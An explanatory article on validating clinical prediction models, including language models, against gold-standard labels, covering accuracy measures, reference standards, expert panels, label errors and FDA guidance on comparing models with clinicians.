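# Validating a clinical prediction model on gold-standard labels: when past cases can show that it is more accurate than clinicians

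## What it means to say a model is more accurate than clinicians

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms, blood results or a scan, and estimates whether the patient has a disease or will suffer some event. Doctors have used simple models for decades, and newer ones use machine learning, including, recently, general-purpose language models. Developers often test a model on the records of past patients for whom a trusted method has already established the right answer. If the model matches those answers more often than clinicians do, the developers report that it is more accurate than clinicians. This claim can mean several different things, and a test on past records supports some of them much better than others.

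The reference standard, or gold standard, is the best available method, such as a biopsy, for establishing whether a patient has the condition. Its result for a single case is that case's label. The comparator is the clinicians whose judgements the model is compared with, or their recorded decisions.

### What a model returns, and when

Most prediction models return a probability. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a set of rules for reporting studies of these models, separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. ADNEX is a diagnostic model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is prognostic.

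Someone can usually check a diagnosis at about the time of the prediction, but the label for a prognosis comes only later, and care in the meantime can change it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, point out that a model which prompts effective treatment will look wrong in some cases because the treatment prevented the event it predicted. The same ought to hold for a doctor who foresees a collapse and prevents it, since the patient's record will contain no collapse.

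Some language models return the name of a disease and no probability. Researchers then simply count how often the name matches the label.

"Retrospective" here means that the patients' care was already over when the model ran, so nobody acted on its output. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, contrast existing datasets, which are convenient and often cheap, with prospective studies, which collect new data for the purpose and more easily reach high quality. They also warn that a model meant to predict death after an operation must use only what doctors know before the operation. A finished record also contains later information, so the tester has to exclude anything learned after the time of prediction.

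Headlines can obscure whether a model took part in patients' care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI reasoning model diagnosed real cases from a Boston emergency department. Some of the cases came from the records of patients the department had already treated, so the model took no part in their care.

### Four hundred past records

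An invented example illustrates the usual measures of accuracy. Suppose a hospital has 400 past records, 200 from patients with a disease and 200 from patients without it. The model and the clinicians each call every case positive or negative.

| | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, called positive | 190 | 160 |
| Diseased, called negative (missed) | 10 | 40 |
| Disease-free, called negative | 170 | 186 |
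| Disease-free, called positive (false alarm) | 30 | 14 |
| Right overall | 360 (90.0%) | 346 (86.5%) |
| Sensitivity | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Specificity | 85.0% | 93.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Negative predictive value | 94.4% | 82.3% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases called positive, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases called negative. The model has higher sensitivity than the clinicians but lower specificity. It finds 30 more of the diseased patients and raises 16 more false alarms, so it classifies 14 more of the 400 cases correctly. Overall accuracy counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, which they almost never are in medicine.

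Prevalence is the share of cases in a group that have the condition, here 50%. A doctor who has just seen a result can use predictive values to judge how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of patients called positive who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of those called negative who do not. Predictive values and overall accuracy both depend on prevalence, so where the disease is rarer, the clinicians can be more accurate overall than the model even if everyone's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

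The model returned 400 probabilities, not yes-or-no answers, and somebody chose a threshold above which a probability counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease and causes more false alarms. The threshold, together with the resulting sensitivity and specificity, is called the operating point.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should come from medical reasoning about harms, using ADNEX as an example. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that treats a cancer. Among 894 women, 434 of them with a malignant tumour, ADNEX at that threshold flagged 414 of the cancers and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours and cleared 296. Sensitivity was 95%, specificity 64%, and overall accuracy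 79%. The threshold is meant to catch cancers even if that means many false alarms, so 79% accuracy is not in itself a poor result. When the researchers corrected the model's probabilities, which had been too low, overall accuracy at the 10% threshold fell, even though the probabilities were closer to the truth.

Clinicians also have operating points, though they seldom state them. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou collected 31 studies, published up to early 2013, that compared simple prediction rules with clinical judgement in the same patients. The rule and the clinicians missed a similar proportion of diagnoses in 36 of the 46 comparisons. The rule missed fewer in only two, and in both it also labelled more people as diseased. The reviewers concluded that most differences probably came from the rules and clinicians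 using different thresholds.

In the 400-record example, too, the model misses fewer diseased patients than the clinicians but raises more false alarms. To learn whether it separates sick from well better than they do, one would raise its threshold until it produced only 14 false alarms, as the clinicians did, and count the diseased patients it still found. The table does not give that count. If the count were above the clinicians' 160, the model would beat them at their own operating point, but if it were below 160, a good deal of the model's 90.0% would come from its greater tendency to call disease.

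A measure that avoids the choice of threshold is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect. The 400 records make 200 × 200 = 40,000 such pairs. The counts in the table settle most of them:

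- 190 × 170 = 32,300 pairs have the diseased case above the threshold and the disease-free case below it, so the model ranks them correctly.
- 10 × 30 = 300 pairs are the other way round, so the model ranks them wrongly.
- The remaining 7,400 pairs have both cases on the same side, and their order depends on the exact scores.

So one row of results only narrows the AUC to somewhere between 0.81 and 0.99. The clinicians answered just yes or no, so their answers give a single point rather than a curve. This is one reason why comparing a model's AUC with clinicians' accuracy is awkward.

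Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. If the model gives 50 patients a risk of about 20%, about ten of them should turn out to have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change its AUC, but would direct even women at extreme risk away from the surgery they need. On their data, ADNEX had a good AUC of 0.91, yet 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied.

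### Four claims in one headline

With the measures in place, the phrase "more accurate than clinicians" can carry at least four claims:

1. On these cases, the model agreed with these labels more often than these clinicians did.
2. The model would be more accurate than clinicians on the patients it is meant for.
3. It would be more accurate than clinicians working as they normally do.
4. Patients would be better off if their doctors used it.

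Each of these claims needs evidence that the previous one does not. In the later sections, each study counts as evidence only for the claims its design can support.

Agreement with the labels can be settled by counting. In the example, the model agrees with 360 labels and the clinicians with 346. Higher agreement doesn't by itself show that the model is right more often, because some of the labels it agrees with may be wrong.

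Applying a result from past records to the intended patients requires evidence that the records resemble them, or better, results from several other places. Riley and colleagues note that most tests on outside data use whatever data happen to be convenient. Performance varies between groups of patients. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC was 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on new data. About a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to tell apart. The paper also reports on a single model for death from covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the plausible range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87.

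The paper calls a single outside test "only a snapshot", and many models have not had even one. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis and related complications after major abdominal surgery, found that 15 of 45 studies included a strictly independent test of the main model. A comparison with clinicians is even less certain than these figures suggest, because it depends on the gap between the model's accuracy and the clinicians', and the clinicians' accuracy also varies from place to place.

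The result can also change greatly depending on whether the clinicians were working normally, as a recent example shows. In October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that organises language models into a simulated panel of doctors, which asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described it as "more than twice as accurate as general physicians" on complex cases. The cases were 304 published puzzles from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). MAI-DxO solved 83.2% of the puzzles, 2.3 times the 36.1% solved by physicians who could look things up.

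EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without references solved 22%, which would make the ratio nearly four. On the emergency records the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%, a ratio of 1.7. All three ratios are calculated correctly, and they differ because either the doctors' resources or the cases were different.

An earlier version of the comparison, from 2025, included only the harsher condition. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult, as they would in ordinary medical work. The 2026 study addresses the objection about textbooks, but it still compares the system with individual physicians rather than the specialist teams that a patient with a truly baffling illness would normally end up seeing. The gap on the puzzles is large enough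 that it might well persist against a fairer comparison group, but nobody has tested this.

Showing that a model benefits patients takes still more evidence. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) say that good discrimination and calibration do not justify concluding that a model can aid decisions. They recommend also calculating net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, with each false positive weighted by its harm relative to the good of a true positive. Net benefit is still calculated from past cases, and it assumes that doctors would do what the model's output implies. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, distinguishes net benefit from clinical impact, meaning demonstrated changes in treatment, use of resources or outcomes once a model is in use.

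The four claims do not strictly build on one another, because a model can be less accurate than clinicians and still help them if its mistakes fall on different patients. And a more accurate model does not help patients if their doctors ignore it or if no treatment follows from the better diagnosis. Sanders and colleagues noted that nearly all of their 31 studies tested the rules apart from clinical judgement, although doctors would normally use a rule to support their judgement.

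EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The study could show whether the system is more accurate than doctors who are seeing live patients. To learn whether the system's output affects how patients fare, researchers would need to compare patients whose doctors had it with patients whose doctors did not.

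## How a gold-standard validation set is built

A validation set is a collection of past cases with trusted labels, on which a team tests a finished model. Machine-learning researchers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during development. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies to avoid that usage when they apply to market a product.

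A model's agreement with the labels is weak evidence of its accuracy unless the team chose the cases and established the labels well, and made its decisions before seeing any results. Suppose a team has built a model that estimates the chance of appendicitis in adults with abdominal pain from their symptoms, physical examination and first blood tests. The team wants to know whether the model is more accurate than emergency doctors who have the same information.

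### Choosing the cases

The team first writes down the model's intended use, including which patients it is for, when it will be used, and what decision it will inform. Then the team defines the target condition. Under FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), this can be a disease, a stage of a disease, or any state that should prompt treatment. For example, some inflamed appendices settle without surgery, so a patient whose pain went away may count as a case of "appendicitis" but not of "appendicitis that needs an operation".

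The eligibility rule, which determines who belongs in the set, should use only facts that doctors have when the model would run. For example, the set could include every adult who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain in 2025. Limiting it to adults who had an abdominal CT scan would not meet this requirement, and it would leave out many of the people doctors sent home, because doctors order scans for patients who already worry them.

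Some patients never enter hospital records. *Symptom checkers* (2026) reviews studies of apps that suggest diagnoses to the public. Nine of these studies used real people and covered a broad range of complaints, and seven of the nine recruited participants at healthcare facilities and took the diagnoses from patient records. Those seven studies leave out people who consult an app and then stay at home, although the apps are meant for them too.

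The team can include every eligible patient in order of arrival (a consecutive sample), take a random subset, or deliberately add patients who have the disease (an enriched sample). Enrichment saves labour when a disease is rare. In its 2022 guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images, the FDA accepts enriched sets of past cases as a possible substitute for a field test, but warns that clinicians will probably perform differently on them than in practice.

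In the 2025 draft, the FDA also discourages relying on a single site and gives three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be enough. It wants companies to process test data only in ways that match real use. If blood results often arrive incomplete, the appendicitis team cannot test only patients with complete results and report the score as though it applied to everyone.

### Keeping the cases away from development

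No patient should appear in both the development data and the validation set. Suppose 500 patients have two scans each, and a team puts 200 of the 1,000 scans into the validation set at random. About 80% of the validation scans will then come from patients whose other scan is in the development data. A model that has learned to recognize a patient by a feature such as an old fracture can score well on those scans without detecting any disease. Putting all of a patient's scans in the same set avoids this.

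Data can also contain features specific to the hospital that collected it. The FDA's example is a collection of skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas. A model trained on them can learn to detect rulers. If the test photographs come from the same clinic, the rulers will help the model on the test too, and the test will not reveal the fault. The FDA therefore says that test data should generally come from sites that supplied no data for development.

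Testing a model on patients from a later period shows whether it still works with newer tests and treatments, but later patients from the same hospital are still subject to most of the same practices. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, argue that neither a held-back portion of the original data nor a later, similar group of patients shows much about how a model will perform at other hospitals. They would treat such scores as upper bounds. That is slightly too strong, since a model can by luck score higher at another hospital, but it will probably score lower.

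Developers of a language model trained on public text can rarely list every patient that text describes. The most practical way to separate validation cases from training data may therefore be by date, using cases that had not been published when training ended.

Someone other than the developers should hold the validation set. The FDA asks companies to describe the controls that keep test data out of development, and to mask the data from the clinical team so that nobody adjusts the study to fit the data.

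### What can serve as the truth

According to the FDA's 2007 guidance, the choice of reference standard depends on opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators, and the standard need not be free of error. The usual sources of gold-standard labels can each be wrong in different ways.

| Source of the label | In the appendicitis example | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue diagnosis | A pathologist examines the removed appendix | Pathologists disagree on borderline specimens; a biopsy can miss the diseased spot; patients without surgery have no result |
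| Laboratory test | None is decisive; a culture does this job for many infections | Poor sampling or handling; differences between laboratories; a debatable cut-off |
| Follow-up for a later event | A call a month later establishes whether the patient had surgery | Patients drop out; treatment prevents the event; a new illness begins after the prediction |
| Expert panel | Three surgeons read the whole record | Shared mistaken beliefs; one member sways the others; the record omits something |
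| Chart review | One researcher reads the discharge summary | The researcher inherits the treating doctor's mistake; notes are incomplete |
| Billing codes | The bill carries a code for appendicitis | Staff choose codes for payment; a code can reflect a suspicion that tests later ruled out |

The methods near the top of the table give better evidence about each patient but often cover fewer patients. Billing codes exist for nearly everyone but are the weakest evidence. Cabitza and colleagues point out that the same clinical state can legitimately be coded differently depending on context and expertise. They also warn against treating laboratory and imaging results as objective, since errors can enter before, during and after the measurement.

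A realistic label for the appendicitis set would combine pathology for patients who had surgery with a follow-up call for the rest. The FDA accepts such combinations and treats the rule for combining the results as part of the standard. But if a patient's mild appendicitis settled at home, the caller would learn of no operation and the team would wrongly record a negative label.

The FDA also describes a design for studies in which the best standard is too burdensome to use on everyone. The team applies a less burdensome method to all patients, then applies the best standard to every patient on whom the new test and that method disagree and to a random sample of those on whom they agree. The ordinary formulas for sensitivity and specificity give biased results under this design, so a statistician has to correct for the share of each group that received the best standard. A team working from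 old records often cannot use this design, because no one can examine the appendix of a patient who went home well a year ago. It has to rely on the tests doctors ordered at the time, which depended on how strongly the doctors suspected disease.

Ideally, labellers have better information than the model. Digital Diagnostics, which sells software for detecting diabetic eye disease, describes its own trial as an example in *What is a reference standard?* Graders at an independent reading centre at the University of Wisconsin had three-dimensional retinal scans and wide-field stereo photographs, while the software had only two-field photographs. The centre used a grading scale from an earlier study that had tracked how the disease progresses. A new study of that kind would have meant leaving patients untreated to see who lost sight. The company argues that using labels from a single clinician,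 or from a group judging images for ordinary care, would have tested the software against those clinicians' habits. The argument is sound, though the company has a commercial interest in making it.

### Blinding and incorporation bias

Incorporation bias arises when the result being evaluated helps to determine the label. Suppose three surgeons decide from the whole record whether a patient had appendicitis, and the record includes the model's predicted risk of 88%. In a doubtful case, that figure may lead them to assign a positive label, and the prediction then counts as correct partly because it influenced the label.

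The answers of the clinicians being compared with the model can leak into the label in the same way, which favours them. Bertens and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies published up to May 2012 in which two or more experts made the final diagnosis from several tests. In six, the panel saw the treating physician's discharge or preliminary diagnosis. If those physicians were also compared with the model, the label would partly repeat their answers.

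A model can also match the label by reconstructing its definition if both use the same data. For example, clinical definitions of sepsis rely partly on blood pressure and laboratory values, which sepsis models take as inputs. In *Reply to Schouten et al.*, Bilika and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar problem with nociplastic pain, a type of pain with no objective test. They had compared clinical criteria with the judgement of an expert panel, and both relied on features such as widespread pain. They concede that this overlap may have inflated the agreement, although the experts had classified the cases before the criteria were published.

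Withholding information from labellers leads them to make more mistakes. *Eustachian tube dysfunction* (2018), a study of tests for a disorder of the passage between the middle ear and the throat, hid the results of those tests from its expert panel, except for tympanometry, which measures how the eardrum moves. The panel saw the tympanometry results because clinics already use the test widely. This made the panel's diagnoses closer to normal practice but weakened the evidence on tympanometry itself.

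Staged unblinding is a compromise. The panel classifies each patient without the result under evaluation, and then again with it, so that the team can count how many diagnoses changed. Only two of the 81 studies in the survey did this. Of the 53 that described what the panel had seen, 32 withheld at least one result and 21 withheld nothing. In 23 of those 32, the panel did not see the result of the test under evaluation.

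Labellers should also work without seeing one another's answers, at least at first. The FDA recommends independent assessments in its 2025 draft. A junior doctor who hears a professor's opinion first may adopt it, and the team would then wrongly count their matching answers as independent agreement.

### How many labellers, and how they settle disagreements

If each labeller is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. In practice, majorities are right less often, because a case that misleads one expert tends to mislead others. Adding labellers still helps, especially in catching mistakes caused by lapses in attention.

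In the Bertens survey, 29 of the 63 studies that gave a panel size used two members, 18 used three, and the largest panel had nine. The reviewers thought three or fewer was low, because researchers convene a panel when the diagnosis is hard. A panel with an even number of members can also tie when it votes.

In 51 studies the panel decided in a joint meeting, and in 17 it took the majority of individual verdicts. A meeting lets someone point out a detail that the rest missed, but it also lets a confident member sway the others. Bertens and colleagues found no good evidence that either method is better. Experts commonly label alone, and the panel discusses only the cases on which they disagree. This saves a lot of work and keeps some of the benefit of both methods, but nobody revisits a mistake that every labeller made.

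Some cases will still be doubtful, and the team has to decide beforehand how to handle them. Dropping them makes the set easier than real practice, and forcing a yes or no adds labels that are close to guesses. It is better to record how certain the panel was and run the analysis three times, with the doubtful cases counted as diseased, counted as disease-free, and left out. In the earlier 400-record example, the model led the clinicians by 14 records, so reversing seven labels could erase the lead if the model had got those records right and the clinicians had got them wrong. Twenty-five of the 58 studies that described their classification used graded certainty, with up to six categories.

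Bertens and colleagues found that 67 of the 81 studies (83%) left out key information about how their panels worked, and only 29 described how the panels handled disagreements. Reporting did not improve over the years, even after guidelines appeared. The survey is old and mostly concerns conventional tests, so practice may have changed, but Cabitza and colleagues were still objecting to labels from single experts in 2026.

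### Measuring agreement between labellers

Raw percentage agreement can flatter labellers when the disease is rare. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of positive calls but assigned them at random, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two labellers read two sets of 1,000 cases and disagree on 60 cases in each.

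| | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 20 | 470 |
| Only labeller A positive | 30 | 30 |
| Only labeller B positive | 30 | 30 |
| Both negative | 920 | 470 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

In the rare-disease set, each labeller calls 5% of cases positive. Chance alone gives agreement of 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. The low kappa reflects a real problem, since the labellers agree on only 20 of the 80 cases that at least one of them calls positive. A model's sensitivity measured against either labeller would depend on very unreliable positive labels. The 94% agreement doesn't reveal this because almost all of it comes from the healthy cases.

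However, kappa also falls as the disease becomes rarer, even if the labellers are equally skilled. Two labellers who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and make unrelated mistakes agree on 90.5% of cases whatever the prevalence. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the patients have the disease, but 0.45 if one in twenty does. Kappas from sets with different prevalence are therefore not comparable, and a fixed cut-off for "good" kappa means little.

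The FDA warned in 2007 that both overall agreement and kappa can mislead when comparing two tests. Its statistician Biswas, in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, also argues that these common measures are not always appropriate. The safest course is to publish the four counts from the two-by-two table, so readers can work out agreement on positives and negatives separately. In the Bertens survey, only 17 of the 81 studies reported a kappa or a percentage. The Eustachian tube researchers used a workable method. They split six experts into two panels of three and gave 20 of the patients to both panels to compare their verdicts.

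### When the truth is a matter of judgement

For many conditions, including much of psychiatry, no tissue sample or laboratory test can settle the diagnosis. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) propose that researchers should report accuracy, sensitivity and specificity only when their reference standard is a widely accepted gold standard or, failing that, a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. Researchers who have neither can still compare the model with another method, but should report the result as agreement.

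The FDA had taken the same position in 2007 and supplied the terms to use. Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparison method's positive cases that the new test also calls positive. Negative percent agreement is the same for negatives. They are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a panel calls 100 of 1,000 cases positive, and a model calls 80 of those positive along with 60 of the other 900. Positive percent agreement is 80% and negative percent agreement is 93.3%. If the model is the comparison method instead, positive percent agreement falls to 57%, because the panel agrees with only 80 of the model's 140 positives. The FDA therefore asks companies to state which method they used as the comparison.

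A new method and the reference standard can agree and both be wrong, and where they disagree the new method may be right. If three radiologists set the labels by looking at the same images as the model, and the comparators are other radiologists, a comparator who correctly disagrees with the panel is marked wrong. A model trained on reports from the panel's own hospital may score higher by reproducing the panel's habits. Such a study can show only that the model is closer to the panel than the comparators are, not that it is more accurate.

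Bertens and colleagues defend panels on roughly the grounds that a strict rule would leave large parts of medicine without any accuracy studies, and that a panel weighing all the evidence is much like good clinical practice. This defense is strongest for panels that have follow-up or better tests than the comparators had, since those panels use information that nobody had at the time. The FDA also allows a middle course, in which experts write explicit clinical criteria that then serve as the standard. They should write these criteria independently of the new test's results, ideally before specimen collection begins.

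### What the FDA asks for now

The FDA makes its most detailed requests in the 2025 draft. It asks a company to explain how it established the reference standard, how uncertain that standard is, and how it handled equivocal or missing results. If clinicians set the labels, the FDA also asks for the grading protocol, the information the clinicians saw, their number and qualifications, how they were blinded, how much they varied, and whether that variation is within accepted limits for the task. For radiology detection software, the FDA's 2022 guidance adds that the analysis should account for uncertainty about the truth, including in the confidence intervals where appropriate.

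The FDA's 2022 guidance is final but not binding, and its 2025 guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include finalising that draft and issuing a first draft guidance on generative AI. So far the agency has published only a discussion paper on generative systems, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the agency is asking for views on a "competency-based approach". The FDA therefore has no settled rule specific to generative AI on what should count as the right answer when a company tests a language model on past cases.

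### Freezing the set and using it once

When the labels are final, the team stores a numbered version of the set and stops editing it. Before anyone runs the model, the team also writes a dated plan that fixes the threshold, the main measure, the comparison with clinicians and the criteria for success. For appendicitis, the plan might be to flag every patient with a predicted risk of 15% or more, and to call the model better only if it misses fewer cases than the doctors without raising more false alarms. If the team instead tries every threshold on the validation set and reports the best one, it has fitted the threshold to chance features of those patients.

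After testing a model, developers often find bad labels among the cases it got "wrong". Correcting only those labels can never lower the model's score. In the 400-record example, the model disagreed with 40 labels. If a new panel reviewed those 40 and reversed ten, the model's accuracy would rise from 90% to 92.5%. The panel would not have checked the 360 matches, and in some of those the model and the label were probably both wrong. The FDA calls rechecking only the disagreements "discrepant resolution" and gave it special attention in 2007. A fair recheck includes a random sample of the matches, and the reviewers should not know which cases are matches. In its 2025 draft, the FDA asks for a detailed plan for dealing with incorrect labels.

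Testing repeatedly on the same set does similar damage. Suppose 20 versions of a model each have a true accuracy of 85%. On 400 cases, their scores have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 88% on average if their mistakes are unrelated. Versions of one model share many mistakes, so the best score overstates accuracy by less than this, but it still overstates it. For this reason the FDA wants to know exactly which version a company tested and how it differs from the one on sale, and wants a justification for any repeated test. If the team changes the model in response to the result, the set has become development data, and the new version needs to be tested on cases that nobody has used.

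## What wrong or missing labels do to measured accuracy

Even a carefully built validation set contains some wrong labels, and sets made from old records often lack trustworthy labels for some patients. Both faults change measured accuracy. Depending on how they arose, they can hide a real advantage of the model over clinicians or make it seem to have one when it doesn't. In simple cases, researchers can use arithmetic to work out which has happened.

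### Labels that are wrong at random

In the earlier example of 400 records, half of them from diseased patients, suppose the table's labels are correct, so the model's true sensitivity is 95% and its true specificity is 85%. Now suppose the labels come instead from a cheaper method that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and whose errors are independent of the model's.

The cheaper method gives a positive label to 180 of the 200 diseased patients and to 20 of the 200 disease-free ones. The model calls 95% of the 180 positive, which is 171, and 15% of the 20, which is 3. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 174 out of 200, or 87%. In general, if *p* is the prevalence, *a* and *b* are the sensitivity and specificity of the labels, and *s* and *t* are those of the model:

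apparent sensitivity = [*p* × *a* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *t*)] / [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)]

The denominator counts everyone with a positive label, whether or not the label is correct, and the numerator counts those whom the model also calls positive. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives this formula and the corresponding one for specificity.

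For a perfect model, *s* and *t* are both 1, and the formula reduces to the share of positive labels that are right. Here that share is 180 out of 200, so the model's apparent sensitivity is 90%. Its apparent specificity and overall agreement with the labels are also 90%.

The same labels lower a model's apparent sensitivity far more when the disease is rare. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the method correctly labels 90 of them positive but also labels 90 healthy patients positive. A perfect model agrees with only 90 of the 180 positive labels, so its apparent sensitivity is 50%, although it still agrees with 90% of all the labels.

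Random mistakes of this kind do not change whether the model or the clinicians score higher on overall accuracy, as long as the mistakes are equally common in diseased and disease-free patients. In the 400 records, the model's true accuracy is 90%, but it agrees with the labels 82% of the time. For the clinicians, the figures are 86.5% and 79.2%, so the model's lead shrinks from 3.5 points to 2.8. But if disease is missing from the labels more often than it is wrongly recorded, the comparison shifts in favor of whichever diagnoses disease less readily.

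Someone who knows how often the labels are wrong can reverse the formula to estimate a test's true accuracy. In Sherwin's example, a test agrees with 38 of 50 positive labels and 48 of 60 negative ones, so its apparent sensitivity is 76% and its apparent specificity is 80%. If the labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's true figures are 91% and 86%. If the labels instead have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, the same counts give 85% and 100%, though the test's specificity actually works out at 101.5%. That is impossible, so either chance has distorted the counts or the assumed error rates are wrong.

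Those error rates usually have to come from another source. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, reworked a study that tested cell samples against biopsy for detecting precancerous changes in patients with HIV. Using two figures for the accuracy of biopsy from another study, they raised the estimated sensitivity of the cell samples from 65% to 89%. In their simulations, the correction gave the right values when the test and the reference standard made mistakes independently, but failed when their mistakes were correlated. Even with independent mistakes, it could return impossible values when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%.

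### Mistakes that the labels share with a rater

Suppose 100 yes-or-no cases include ten wrong labels, and a rater (a clinician or a model) is right on 90 of the cases. If the rater's ten mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, about one will fall on a wrongly labelled case, where the rater and the label will agree because only two answers are possible. They will disagree on the other nine of the rater's mistakes and the other nine wrong labels, so they will agree on about 82 cases.

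A second rater is also right on 90 cases, but five of this rater's mistakes fall on wrongly labelled cases. That leaves five disagreements of each kind, and an agreement of 90. Each shared mistake removes two disagreements:

agreement = 100 − label mistakes − rater's mistakes + 2 × shared mistakes

| Rater | Truly right | Mistakes shared with the labels | Agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
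| Independent mistakes | 90 | 1 | 82 |
| Half of mistakes shared | 90 | 5 | 90 |
| Never wrong | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Less accurate, most mistakes shared | 86 | 8 | 92 |

The least accurate rater in the table has the highest score. Sherwin's correction would not reveal the problem, because if half the patients are diseased and the mistakes are evenly spread, it gives an estimated true accuracy of 100% for the rater with five shared mistakes.

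Shared mistakes also distort sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which the reference test finds only half of the diseased patients but has no false positives, and the new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the two tests err independently, the new test's apparent sensitivity is also 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among diseased patients, it rises to 96%. In that case, out of 200 diseased patients, the reference finds 100, and the new test finds 96 of those but only 64 of the 100 that the reference missed. The missed patients count as disease-free, so the new test's misses among them don't lower its apparent sensitivity.

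When a model's training labels came from the same process as the test labels, the two share mistakes that raise the model's measured accuracy. This can happen even when no patient appears in both sets. Clinicians gain in the same way when they trained like the panel members or work from the same guidelines and images. In many comparisons both sides gain, and the measured lead depends partly on which side gains more.

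Agreement among labellers cannot show that their labels are correct. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* proposes having several experts read the same data, using kappa to estimate how unreliable their labels are, and then correcting for that unreliability. This accounts for mistakes on which the experts differ, but a mistake they all make raises kappa.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Correcting only the labels that a model disagrees with can never lower its score, because the review can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Suppose a model agrees with 900 of 1,000 labels. An expert reviews the 100 disagreements, but not the 900 agreements, and sides with the model on 60, so the score rises from 90% to 96%.

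The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise the score. Here it would settle about 50 of the 100 cases in the model's favour and bring the score to 95%.

Checking only the cases where two tests disagree can leave their shared errors hidden. In an FDA example, a new test and an imperfect standard agree on 211 of 220 patients (95.9%). Resolving the nine disagreements with a true reference standard raises the agreement to 219 (99.5%). The example also gives every patient's true status, which shows that both tests were wrong on seven of the 211 patients and missed the disease in six of those seven. The new test's sensitivity is 98% (45 of 46) in the revised table, but its true sensitivity is 86% (44 of 51).

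The review can also lower the clinicians' measured accuracy. Suppose they had agreed with 880 of the original 1,000 labels, including 45 of the 60 that the expert reversed. Those 45 cases now count as wrong and the other 15 as right, so their total falls to 850. The model's lead over them grows from two percentage points to 11.

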